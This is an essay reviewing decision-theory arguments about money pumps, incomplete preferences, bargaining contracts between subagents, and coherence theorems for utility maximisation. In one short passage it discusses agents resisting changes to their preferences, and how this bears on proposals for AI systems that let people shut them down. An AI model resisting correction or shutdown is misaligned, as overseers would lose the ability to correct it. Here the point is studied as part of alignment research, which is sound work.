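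They prove that this condition is equivalent to *betweenness*, provided that the agent's choices maximise continuous preferences and the agent prefers better chances of better prizes. Betweenness, which is weaker than independence, means that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

The urn agent can satisfy it. So far its rule covers only lotteries with a single prize, but we can extend it by defining a lottery's value v as the average utility of its outcomes, counting any outcome worse than v twice. For a chance p of a prize with utility 1, this gives p/(p + 2(1 − p)), which is w(p). In Allais's first choice, the lottery is worth (0.10 × 1.15 + 0.89)/1.01, or 0.995, and the sure million is worth 1, so the agent prefers the sure million, as many people do.

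To see that the extended rule satisfies betweenness, rewrite it as

Σ pᵢ · kᵢ · (uᵢ − v) = 0

Here pᵢ and uᵢ are the probability and utility of outcome i, and kᵢ is 2 if uᵢ is below v and 1 otherwise. If two lotteries have the same value v, this sum is zero for both. The sum for a mixture of them is a weighted average of their sums, so it is zero too, and the mixture also has value v.

Gul and Lantto's condition still lets this agent take its past into account when it draws a white ball. At the start, it could get only an 11% chance of $1 million, so the certain million is a new option.

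Betweenness also makes decision problems easier to solve. In an example from Gul and Lantto, someone is equally happy with two plans for getting to work: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. They should then be just as happy to drive if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Gul and Lantto prove that this requirement is also equivalent to betweenness under the same assumptions. An agent that meets it can work out what to do in each kind of weather separately, which keeps one of the practical advantages of separability.

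Machina's mother violates even this weaker condition. She liked a coin flip best at the start, yet after the first flip she declines another, although her alternatives are the same as before. Gul and Lantto set her case aside because it concerns fairness in sharing something indivisible, which they think may matter less to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. That isn't quite enough reason to exclude it, since an agent can care about fairness and still want to avoid being exploited.

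### Do people ignore past risks?

In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) tested whether people behave like Machina's agent. They recruited 377 people, mainly students, at the University of Nottingham and gave each of them one task for real money, with a choice between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14.

One group made this choice immediately. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, knowing that six would eliminate them with nothing. A third group had to pick six of eight squares, only one of which would eliminate them. Participants in the second and third groups each had a 25% chance of reaching the choice.

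| Before the choice | Number who chose | Number who gambled |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 48 | 27 (56%) |
| One risk | 50 | 24 (48%) |
| Six risks | 46 | 24 (52%) |

If the survivors had reasoned as Machina suggests, they would have compared a 20% chance of £14 with a 25% chance of £8, and more of them should have gambled than in the first group. But people who have just been lucky might instead become more cautious. Cubitt and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups (χ² = 0.67).

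Machina's prediction applies only to people who violate independence, so the researchers used hypothetical questions to check whether participants did. About 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a certain £8, while 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. In all, 55% of participants violated independence in the direction Machina's argument requires and never in the opposite direction.

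The share who gambled was 6 percentage points lower among survivors than in the first group. The groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 23 points lower to 11 points higher, but it excludes anything like the 35-point rise in the hypothetical questions. One complication is that in Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer's 2005 report of the same experiment, halving the probabilities had no overall effect on the hypothetical choices. The squares reduced the probabilities to a quarter, which the questions did not test. But a similar question with probabilities a fifth as large also produced a rise of about 35 points, so a quarter was probably small enough.

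Only 4 of the 144 participants who made a choice mentioned anything that had happened earlier when they explained it. Previous experiments had likewise found more violations of other principles of choice over time than of separability. Thierry Post and colleagues' study of the television show *Deal or No Deal* did find that contestants' appetite for risk varied with their earlier luck, but this is weaker evidence because lucky and unlucky contestants faced different prizes and offers.

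Many people seem to both violate independence and ignore past risks, the combination that the money pump exploits. Machina's remedy might protect them, but they do not appear to use it.

### Should past risks matter?

Suppose one person draws a white ball from Raiffa's urn and then chooses between $1 million and the gamble, while another is offered the same choice without drawing a ball. From now on, they have the same options and the same chances. Under Machina's remedy, if both have the preferences described above, the first should gamble and the second should take the million. Raiffa asked whether anyone's choice after a white ball should depend on what they would have received for an orange one, and he expected the answer to be no. Gustafsson would agree, since he thinks it irrational to care about opportunities one has already lost.

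It is also unclear how far back the agent should look. If a train strike had left it with only an even chance of reaching the urn, should it count that risk? The further back it looks, the smaller the probabilities become, and w(p) is very close to p/2 when p is small. So if every other branch had paid nothing, an agent that counted enough past risks would choose almost exactly like an expected utility maximiser.

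The record could start when the agent makes its plan, since the remedy is meant to let the agent carry out that plan. The proof that the agent avoids sure losses works from any starting point. But choosing a starting point for the agent's own protection does not explain why the earlier risks should matter to it.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, offer such an explanation for cases like the mother's. They suggest that a chance of getting something can be good for a person in itself, and that a 50% chance of a prize can be worth more than half as much as the prize. By flipping the coin, the mother gives each child something of value, and she would take it away if she ignored the result.

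Bradley and Stefánsson apply this idea to a harder case with three people. A decision maker can give a good to the first person or toss a coin to decide which of the other two gets it, but choosing the coin slightly reduces the good's value. Before the toss, the decision maker prefers the coin because it spreads the chances. After the toss, giving the good to the first person would avoid the small loss. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the decision maker should still give it to the winner, to preserve the benefit of the chances. A sophisticated agent can foresee that it will do this and choose the coin.

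They also explain why the mother should not flip again. If she flips a second time because the first child won, that child's overall chance was only a quarter, and the other child's was three-quarters. This is a good reason not to give in to the loser, but it assumes that she would have accepted the first result if the second child had won. If she would have flipped again either way, each child would still have had an even chance, and the second flip would only have wasted time.

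Bradley and Stefánsson do not think every past risk should count. They consider an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on red rather than black, because they know the chance of red is one-third. If both bets also win on green, they prefer black, because they know the chance of black or green is two-thirds. Now suppose they learn that the ball is not green before they choose between red and black. The chances are no longer known, and the remaining bets are the same, whether or not green would have won. Here Bradley and Stefánsson see no lasting benefit in sticking to the original plan, and would rather give up reduction than separability.

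Such a benefit is harder to find in the problem with the million. An 89% chance of nothing did the agent no good, so the agent has no benefit to preserve by gambling. Thoma's defence of agents like Frieda does not require such a benefit. She asks whether Frieda wants particular gambles for their own sake or only for what they might bring her.

If Frieda wants them for their own sake, we cannot criticise her for ending up with less money. Someone might value certainty so much that they would choose a guaranteed small prize over a lottery in which every prize is larger. If we may not question what people ultimately want, we cannot call even this choice irrational.

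If Frieda cares only about outcomes, paying to bind herself is a mistake, because she ends up with less money whatever happens. But then she has no special reason to follow her preference between the gamble and the million. In Thoma's example, the Cookie Monster wants only cookies and can keep 40 of them or toss a coin for 100. His love of cookies does not settle how much risk he should take to get them. If Frieda's desire for money similarly permits either choice after a white ball, she can gamble even though she then prefers the million. Or she can plan to take the million and refuse to pay the fee, despite her earlier preference for the gamble. Either way, she avoids the loss without having to adopt preferences that satisfy independence.

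Unlike a resolute agent with cyclic preferences, Frieda only has to accept a different level of risk. But this defence assumes that wanting money leaves one free to choose how much risk to take. Someone would deny this if they thought that utilities measure how strongly Frieda wants each outcome and that she should maximise their average. They would then need an argument for expected utility theory that does not rely on money pumps.

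## Would such an agent bargain its way to a utility function?

Most of the agents described so far avoid sure losses but can still miss sure gains. In 2023 Wentworth and Lorell argued that an agent with incomplete preferences could do better by committing to rank the options it had left unranked. If so, only an agent with a utility function would have no reason to change.

Wentworth retracted his 2019 case for committees in which every member has a veto because Soares persuaded him that the members would do better to strike a bargain before any offers arrived. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell describe that bargain informally and hope that someone else will make the argument rigorous.

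### A deal over pizza

John and David share a pizza, and each has a veto over swapping it. Wentworth and Lorell give them these utilities.

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings, so no utility function fits their choices.

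In the proposed deal, John gives up his veto over swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his over swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking, with sausage at the top, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Wentworth and Lorell do not say how likely each offer is, so the calculations below use their utilities but not their figures. Suppose the pair is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. Someone then makes one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni, in exchange for whatever the pair has. Each row of this table has a probability of one quarter.

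| They start with | Someone offers | Result with vetoes | Result with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Anchovy | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |
| Anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

With vetoes, John's expected utility is (2 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75 and David's is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25. The deal raises John's to 2 and David's to 2.5. John does worse in the first row and David in the last, but each gains more from the other's concession than he loses from his own. The deal leaves the chance of anchovy at one half and shifts a probability of one quarter from mushroom to pepperoni.

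### Why the deal needs a lottery

The same deal can fail if one of them has to concede more often than the other. If the chance of starting with mushroom is only 1/4, David has to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy three times as often as John has to accept anchovy in place of mushroom. The full deal would then lower David's expected utility, so he would not sign it.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When John and David sign the contract, they draw lots to decide whether David gives up his veto. In this example he should give it up with probability 1/3.

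| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1.375 | 2.625 |
| Full deal | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| David gives way with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

With these utilities, any probability between 1/6 and 2/3 would leave both better off. The advantage of 1/3 is that it keeps the chance of anchovy at exactly 3/4 and only moves an eighth of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Both want that change however strong their preferences are, so we only need to know how they rank the pizzas.

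The general argument applies to any three options A, B and C where the group prefers B to A but does not rank C against either. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. Let p be the probability that the contract makes the group trade A for C, and q the probability that it makes the group trade C for B.

1. Raising p makes C a more likely result, and raising q makes it less likely.
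2. Set both to 1. If C is now more likely than it was without a contract, lower p until the chance of C returns to its original level. If C is now less likely, lower q instead.
3. Such a point always exists, because the chance of C changes continuously and lowering p or q all the way to 0 would overshoot.
4. The chance of C is now what it was without a contract, but some probability has moved from A to B, which the group prefers.

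If preferences have gaps but are not strongly incomplete, a utility function already fits them. Suppose the group ranks neither X against Y nor Y against Z. Then it cannot rank X against Z either, because that would make its preferences strongly incomplete. The options therefore fall into classes with no preferences inside them, and by transitivity every option in one class ranks above every option in the next. We can number the classes from the bottom and use the numbers as utilities. Wentworth's four pizzas from 2019 are an example, with pepperoni and mushroom in the same class.

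So whenever no utility function fits a group's preferences, some contract would improve on them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group will end up with a utility function unless bargaining breaks down.

Even if this argument is right, the resulting utility function only ranks pizzas, and the agent need not rank lotteries over pizzas by their expected utility. The argument also gives no reason to change to the agent that drew a ball from Raiffa's urn. That agent violated independence, but its preferences were complete, so it has no gaps in them to fill by bargaining.

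### Short-sighted vetoes

John and David judge each offer by comparing it with the pizza they have. Thornley objects that an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to choose this way. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality never misses a sure gain that it can foresee, so it gains nothing from committing to a ranking. A short-sighted agent will miss some sure gains, but it never learns of them, so it has no reason to commit either.

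Wentworth and Lorell had noticed that John and David, oddly, look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that the foresight might come from outside the agent. A designer might choose a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance, or evolution or AI training might shape them.

Thornley accepts that this could happen but thinks it differs from what money-pump arguments were meant to show, because the agent no longer has a reason of its own to change. He also doubts that completing the agent's preferences will always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between A and B, which it does not rank. Half the time, choosing B would let it trade up to A⁺, and the other half, choosing A would let it trade up to B⁺. Whichever choice the designer builds in, the agent misses an improvement half the time. If the first case instead has probability 0.6, an agent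 that always chooses B still misses an improvement 40% of the time. Only an agent with foresight can avoid every miss, and it can do so without completing its preferences.

This exploits a weakness that Wentworth and Lorell themselves mention. Moving probability from one option to another can change which trades are available later. They expect to fix this by having John and David value each pizza partly for what they could trade it for. For example, if many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, John and David would both want a mushroom pizza. They would value it less as they ran out of time to find a vegetarian, or if they learned there were fewer vegetarians than they thought. The contract would then have to specify a policy for responding to such changes, rather than a fixed ranking.

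Foresight alone would not help John and David as much as it helps a single agent. John can foresee that once they have an anchovy pizza, David will veto swapping it for pepperoni, so John vetoes the anchovy unless David promises to allow that swap. A single agent that plans to go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni only has to follow its own plan.

Randomising does not prevent every missed gain either. One reader imagines that people offer pepperoni for anchovy three times as often as they offer anchovy for mushroom, so David gives up his veto only a third of the time. If the pair starts with mushroom and gets one offer of each kind, it will usually stop at anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni, so this isn't a missed sure gain. But if offers of anchovy for mushroom were more common, John would give up his veto only some of the time. Whenever he kept it, they would stay with mushroom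 and miss the pepperoni they both prefer.

Wentworth replies that he only meant to show that some contract improves on strongly incomplete preferences, not that this one is the best. This answers the reader's objection, but the missed pepperoni is still a problem for his conclusion. After the draw, the pair's preferences fit a utility function that ranks mushroom and anchovy equally and pepperoni above both. Wentworth and Lorell allow a utility maximiser to refuse a swap between equally ranked options, so a short-sighted maximiser can still miss a sure gain.

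### Trades that may never come

Wentworth's main reply to Thornley is that foresight is not enough, because the agent also has to know which trades will be available. When someone offers John and David anchovy for mushroom, they do not know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Wentworth thinks small decision trees hide this problem by treating most trades as impossible.

Thornley answers that an agent can estimate the odds of a pepperoni offer. If it thinks the chance is even and plans to accept, it is choosing between mushroom for certain and an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy. It may have a preferential gap between these options too, in which case Thornley sees nothing wrong with keeping the mushroom pizza.

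A reader objected that the swap is surely better, since half the time it leads to something the agent prefers and it never leads to anything the agent ranks lower. Thornley shows that the principle behind this objection would force an agent into cyclic preferences. Let A and B be unranked, and let a plus or minus sign mean a penny more or less. The agent would have to prefer each of these to the next.

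1. B
2. An even chance of B⁻ or A⁺
3. A
4. An even chance of A⁻ or B⁺
5. B

At each step, the option higher on the list gives the agent something better in one case and something unranked in the other. The list ends where it began, so following the principle would make the agent's preferences cyclic. Anyone who thinks preferences should not be cyclic must therefore reject the principle as a requirement of rationality. Wentworth can still appeal to his contract, which does not rely on the principle because it keeps the chance of anchovy fixed and moves probability only from mushroom to pepperoni.

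### One agent instead of two

John and David both benefit from the contract because each man's concession compensates the other. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth suggested that a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences would commit itself in the same way, though he had not worked through the mathematics. Petersen doubted this and asked for an example in which the agent itself, rather than a set of negotiating members, prefers the commitment.

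The first pizza problem, with its single offer, comes close. Suppose one agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and does not rank anchovy against either. If it normally keeps what it has unless it prefers the offer, it gets the results in the "vetoes" column. It does not prefer the deal's result in any row of the table. The deal would give it anchovy instead of mushroom in the first row and pepperoni instead of anchovy in the last, and it does not rank either pair. But overall, the deal would replace a quarter chance of mushroom with a quarter chance of pepperoni.

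Philosophers disagree about problems of this kind, which they call *opaque sweetening*. In the standard example, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two unranked prizes goes in which of two closed boxes, and then adds a dollar to one box. However the coin lands, the agent would not rank the contents of one box above the other. Yet the box with the dollar gives the agent the same chance of each prize as the other box, plus a dollar.

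Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer the box with the dollar. They defend Stochastic Dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. This principle implies that the agent with the pizza should prefer the deal. They reject Statewise Maximality, which lets an agent be content with a gamble that is certain not to give it a worse outcome than the alternative would, so that the agent with the pizza may carry on as before.

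If Francis and Gustafsson are right, a single agent has a reason to stop following the status-quo rule in this problem, but it can do so without completing its preferences. An agent that follows Petersen's rule already compares plans by the lotteries they lead to, so it rejects the veto plan before the first offer. That is why Petersen told Wentworth that his agent could not foreseeably do better, by its own standards, with another sequence of actions.

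The agent commits to a plan for one problem and can treat the same pizzas differently in another. Thornley gives the example of an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B⁺. An agent with complete preferences could make the first two swaps only if it were indifferent between A and B, and it would then have to accept B⁺.

Another commenter on Petersen's post argued that an agent can bargain in this way without having members. It could notice that several complete rankings fit its preferences, and trade them off against each other to gain resources. An agent might find a good plan this way, but an agent that compares lotteries directly can find the same plan without treating those rankings as rival interests.

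Wentworth has a better point about whether the gaps will last. He notes that the agent never prefers to keep its gaps in any of Thornley's examples. Thornley largely agrees. An agent that prefers X to Y will usually resist having that preference reversed, because it would then choose Y. An agent with a gap between them does not mind which it gets, so it has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference. Thornley calls this a serious limitation of his proposal for AI systems that allow people to shut them down. He mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that closing one gap can lead the agent to choose between other options in ways that look bad to it now, but had not yet found the argument convincing.

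An agent that plans well doesn't benefit from filling the gaps in its preferences, though doing so may not harm it either. Whether the gaps remain could therefore depend on something as minor as what is convenient for its designer.

### What can stop a group from agreeing

Whether John and David can agree on a contract depends on what each expects. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, but John thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the offer will be anchovy, and David thinks the chance is only 1/4. Each then expects to make his own concession three times as often as the other makes his. With the utilities above, John will sign only if David's probability of giving way is more than one and a half times John's, and David will sign only if it is less than two-thirds of John's, so no lottery satisfies both.

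Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this problem and suggest that people with different beliefs could use bets or insurance to reach agreement. For instance, John could bet David that the offer will be anchovy, and his winnings would help make up for the worse pizza. They do not work out when this would be enough.

Private information is another obstacle. A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* cites a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. Then no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they trade exactly when both would benefit. Each has a reason to misstate the item's value to get a better price, so some worthwhile trades don't happen. The reader adds that a contract that reveals private information only under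 agreed conditions might avoid this, but would probably take a lot of resources.

The theorem poses only a limited problem for John and David. If they know how they both rank the pizzas and how likely each offer is, they can choose the lottery that keeps the chance of anchovy fixed. This benefits both of them even if neither knows how strongly the other feels. They may still fail to agree on how likely David should be to give way, because he wants a probability closer to 1/6 and John wants one closer to 2/3. The theorem applies more directly if John is unsure how David ranks the pizzas, because he then can't tell whether any deal would benefit them both.

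They also have to keep the deal. When someone offers anchovy for mushroom, John prefers to keep the mushroom pizza, and he will get nothing further from David by giving it up. Unless someone can enforce the contract, he has to act against his preference to keep the deal, as a resolute agent with cyclic preferences does. A single agent with a gap between mushroom and anchovy has an easier task, because its plan never requires it to give up something it prefers.

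Some choices don't allow the kind of exchange that the contract relies on. One reader imagines John and David slowly dying on a desert island, with a chance that a boat will come and rescue only one of them. Neither would agree to let the other go, and the reader thinks one might kill the other before they reached an agreement. They could draw lots for the place on the boat, which would be better for both than a fight. But the loser would have strong reason to break the agreement, and nobody could compensate him later for keeping it.

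Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists over the cost of contracts. If a market has no representative agent, its members could all gain from a contract that completes their preferences, and an outsider who arranged it could take a share of the gains. Wentworth and Lorell ask why nobody has become rich this way. One reader gives the example of neighbours who block each other's building projects. An entrepreneur could offer them a contract under which each gives up some vetoes with a carefully chosen probability.

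The entrepreneur's fee might be too high. The entrepreneur would have to find out what the neighbours want, agree with them on how likely each project is, persuade them to accept a lottery and then enforce the result. If that costs more than the neighbours would gain, they make no mistake by keeping their vetoes, and the group can go on without a utility function.

### Side payments

In the conversation that changed Wentworth's mind, Soares used a simpler kind of bargain. Alice and Bob had refused a pair of trades that would together have given Alice two more peppers and left Bob no worse off, because each trade alone would have hurt one of them. Soares says that capable agents would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, so that each ended up with one more. If the market's rules did not allow such transfers, they would fight to find another way to make them.

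Wentworth asked how they would agree on the size of the payment. Utilities have no common scale, so the two cannot just choose the deal with the highest total. Soares agreed that their utilities alone do not determine the payment, and said that we also need to know what each considers fair. One possibility is that each gets a utility halfway between those of the best and worst deals they might accept, which does not depend on the scale. In the pizza problem with the lottery, David would then give way with probability 5/12, and each would receive half of the most he could hope to gain.

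Soares thinks good enough reasoners could reach a bargain even without side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob know they will face one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each has an expected gain of $499,999.50. Whoever has to pay the dollar would be tempted to refuse, but Soares expects agents with a better decision theory than the usual one to honour the agreement. He also expects very capable AI systems not to pass up such free resources.

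Wentworth answered that many real systems do. The pancreas and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, both use the energy-carrying molecule ATP, but they do not arrange side payments in it. Bacteria have something like an internal energy market, and people in financial markets coordinate badly and may not know such agreements are possible. All of these systems may be hard to exploit yet still miss some sure gains.

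Soares accepted that many existing systems are better at avoiding money pumps than at taking sure gains, but he considered this much weaker than Wentworth's original claim. The weaker claim still matters to anyone trying to describe such systems rather than improve them. Wentworth was willing to bet that most people, too, are better described as hard to money-pump than as maximising a utility function.

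## When does a history-dependent agent count as maximising utility?

Wentworth's bet about people assumes that we can tell who maximises a utility function. But a utility function assigns values to outcomes, and we can include as much or as little in an outcome as we like. An agent that chooses differently after different histories may seem to violate expected utility theory only because we left its history out of the outcomes. If we include the whole history, however, every agent counts as maximising some utility function.

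### A utility function for any behaviour

A history is a full record of the offers an agent meets, the choices it makes and the results of any chance events. An agent's policy is the choice it would make at each point in every possible history. Every agent with internal state has a policy, because its starting state and update rule determine its state at each point in a history, and its choice rule then determines what it does.

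1. Give a history utility 1 if every choice in it follows the policy, and utility 0 otherwise.
2. If the agent follows its policy, its history has utility 1 whatever offers it meets and however the chance events turn out. Its expected utility is therefore 1, whatever the probabilities.
3. No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy has a higher expected utility.

The proof applies even to the agent that paid 3 cents to trade from A to C to B and back to A. Its policy includes paying, so the history in which it pays has utility 1 and the one in which it keeps A for free has utility 0.

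Such a function is useless for prediction, because we can't write the function down until we know the whole policy. It also gets the agent's preferences wrong. The pizza agent prefers a pizza with both toppings to plain cheese, but if it starts with either one and nobody offers it a trade, the function assigns the history utility 1.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, Grace (2021) argues that coherence depends on how an agent's behaviour fits the preferences it actually has. On this view, an observer can't show that an agent is coherent by inventing preferences to fit its behaviour.

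Every agent also counts as a maximiser if all outcomes have the same utility, because every choice is then as good as any other. Anyone who claims that an agent does or does not maximise utility therefore has to state what the outcomes are and assume that some are better than others.

Economists do this when they test shoppers. Suppose that on Saturday peppers cost $1 and mushrooms cost $2, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 peppers and 4 mushrooms. On Sunday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $10 on 4 peppers and 2 mushrooms. Each day the other day's basket would have cost only $8. If the shopper always wants more food, each basket must have a higher utility than the other.

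*Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes tests of this kind for AI models, states the general result, Afriat's theorem. Choices from budgets fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, which rules out circles like this one. The shopper fails the test because the outcomes are baskets of food, but would pass if we counted a pepper bought on Saturday as a different good from one bought on Sunday.

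### New York by two routes

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No utility function over cities alone fits these preferences, because each city would need a higher utility than the other. A utility function that also takes into account the city the traveller came from can fit them, without including the full history.

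Wentworth's method splits an option in two whenever the agent's later preferences depend on how it got there, and repeats this until they no longer do. If we split only New York, then New York from Washington ranks above Boston, and Boston ranks above New York from Philadelphia. This removes the contradiction, but by transitivity it also ranks New York from Washington above New York from Philadelphia. The method requires us to split Boston as well, because someone in Boston would rather be in New York if they came from Washington but not if they came from Philadelphia.

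| | Utility of New York | Utility of Boston |
|---|---|---|
| From Washington | 1 | 0 |
| From Philadelphia | 0 | 1 |

These utilities fit all the traveller's choices. They would still fit if we added 10 to both numbers in the second row, because no trip leads from one row to the other. That is why Wentworth says the traveller cannot have a preference between the two New Yorks.

Including an agent's history in the description of each outcome may not be enough to make the agent a utility maximiser. Suppose someone in Chicago is deciding whether to fly to Washington or Philadelphia. Snow has closed Boston, so they know they will go on to New York either way, and they are choosing between two routes to it. They might prefer one route, or they might be torn, and still be torn when someone adds a penny to one of them. If they are still torn, even though they would rather have the penny, no utility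 function fits their preferences, even when each route to New York counts as a separate outcome. Whether the traveller counts as a maximiser therefore depends on which choices could arise, as well as on how we describe the outcomes.

### Goods by owner

Soares raised the same objection to Wentworth's claim that markets have no utility function. He said we should expect a group of traders to have preferences over who owns what, not over the total number of peppers and mushrooms. A market can reasonably treat a pepper for Alice differently from a pepper for Bob, so its hidden state is just a sign that we picked the wrong outcome space.

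Wentworth accepted the new outcomes but replied that the market still passes up sure gains. For example, Alice and Bob each vetoed one of two trades that together would have given Alice two peppers and left Bob no worse off.

The refusals alone do not rule out a utility function over allocations, because a short-sighted maximiser would also refuse both trades if each made things worse without the other. A gap like the one between pepperoni and mushroom does rule it out. Let X be the allocation in which Alice has 40 peppers and 20 mushrooms and Bob has 20 peppers and 40 mushrooms. Let Y be X with ten of Alice's peppers moved to Bob, and let Y⁺ be Y with one more pepper for Bob from outside.

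1. Alice vetoes a move from X to Y, and Bob vetoes the move back, so X and Y would need equal utility.
2. For the same reasons, X and Y⁺ would need equal utility.
3. But nobody objects to a move from Y to Y⁺, and Bob wants it, so Y⁺ would need a higher utility than Y.

Listing goods by owner therefore removes the contradiction but leaves a gap. Redescribing the market this way would not capture the missed gain. Side payments of the kind Soares described might, but they would change how the market behaves.

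### Which differences count?

Some redescriptions are clearly fair. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. Between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one and leaves the big one for the host. These choices form a cycle only if we ignore manners when describing the options.

The philosopher John Broome asked where this stops. His example, from *Weighing Goods* (1991), is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. As Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Maurice can defend himself by saying that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be up a mountain. He then has four options, in this order:

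1. staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

Maurice's preferences are no longer circular. But if anyone may always split an option in this way, nobody can violate the requirement of transitivity.

Broome offers two remedies. Under the first, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the second, Maurice can list as many outcomes as he likes but must be indifferent between any two that do not differ in such a way. Gustafsson uses the first to stop agents from explaining away a money pump. Anyone who uses either remedy must take a view about what is worth caring about, which people who think rationality is only consistency would want to avoid. Broome concludes that these people must either give up their view of rationality or allow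 any pattern of choices.

Mamou thinks there is another solution. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already contains everything relevant to the agent, so it can't be used to judge whether a description is legitimate. That requires a separate theory of how agents represent their options, and this theory need not include rules about what Maurice should want.

James Dreier proposed asking Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering. Maurice will never face this choice, but if he says yes, he does care about what he turned down, and his preferences are consistent. Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. If she went to Rome knowing that she could have stayed at home, she would be homesick. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home in every case,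 so she fails Dreier's test, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Someone else could share her homesickness and pass the test by coincidence.

Here is how some of the agents with internal state fare if we ask Broome's question about them.

| Agent | Outcomes that its choices do not fit | What we would have to add | Is that worth caring about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina's mother | Who gets the treat | Whether both children had a fair chance | Yes, if fairness matters |
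| Market | Total goods | Who owns them (which still leaves gaps) | Yes, to the owners |
| Agent that drew a white ball | Money | The risks it has already run | Raiffa and Gustafsson think not |
| Agent that paid 3 cents | What it holds and its money | The order of its trades | It is hard to see why |

Broome's principle suits his purpose of judging whether a person's preferences are defensible. It is less useful for a bacterium or a market, because we don't ask either to justify its behaviour. If we want to predict such a system, it is better to test whether a utility function that fits some of its choices also fits others we have not yet seen. The utilities for New York and Boston pass this test if the traveller makes the same trips every month, but the function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does can never pass it.

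### Value only at the end

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, fix the outcome space in advance. At each moment, their agent sees the full state of the world and acts, and the state and the action together determine the next state of the world. Only the world's state at a fixed final time has any value. The agent's choice can depend on the time and the current state of the world, but the agent has no other memory.

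A reader of their post gives an example. A house has a front door and a side door, and both lead to two prize rooms, A and B. Suppose an agent's policy is to go to A from the front door and to B from the side door. The first choice is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, and the second only if B is worth at least as much as A. The policy can therefore be optimal only if the rooms are equally valuable, in which case choosing either room from either door is also optimal.

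The general proof works backwards from the end.

1. The value of any earlier state is the value of the best final state that the agent can reach from it.
2. Suppose that, at the same time step, the policy picks X over Y from one place and Y over X from another. If the policy is optimal, X and Y have equal value.
3. The final state that the policy reaches from X must then be worth the same as the one it reaches from Y.
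4. If a chain of such ties connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they are all equally valuable.
5. If no chain connects them all, we can put tied final states into groups, order the groups by the policy's choices and number them. The policy is optimal for these values, which are not all the same.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, an agent can move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. For it to be maximising utility over states, all the states would have to have equal utility. The same problem arises for the pizza agent with the status-quo rule. Suppose its last offer could be any single swap among a pepperoni pizza, a mushroom pizza and a pepperoni pizza with a penny. It will not swap the mushroom pizza for either pepperoni option, or either pepperoni option for the mushroom pizza. All three would therefore have to have equal utility, which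 would make the penny worth nothing, even though the agent prefers to have it.

The theorem involves no exploiter and no trades. Wentworth and Lorell consider this an advantage, because people often object that nobody will really try to exploit them. They also expect the theorem to hold approximately when a policy only comes close to the best result, in which case the values in step 2 need only be close to each other.

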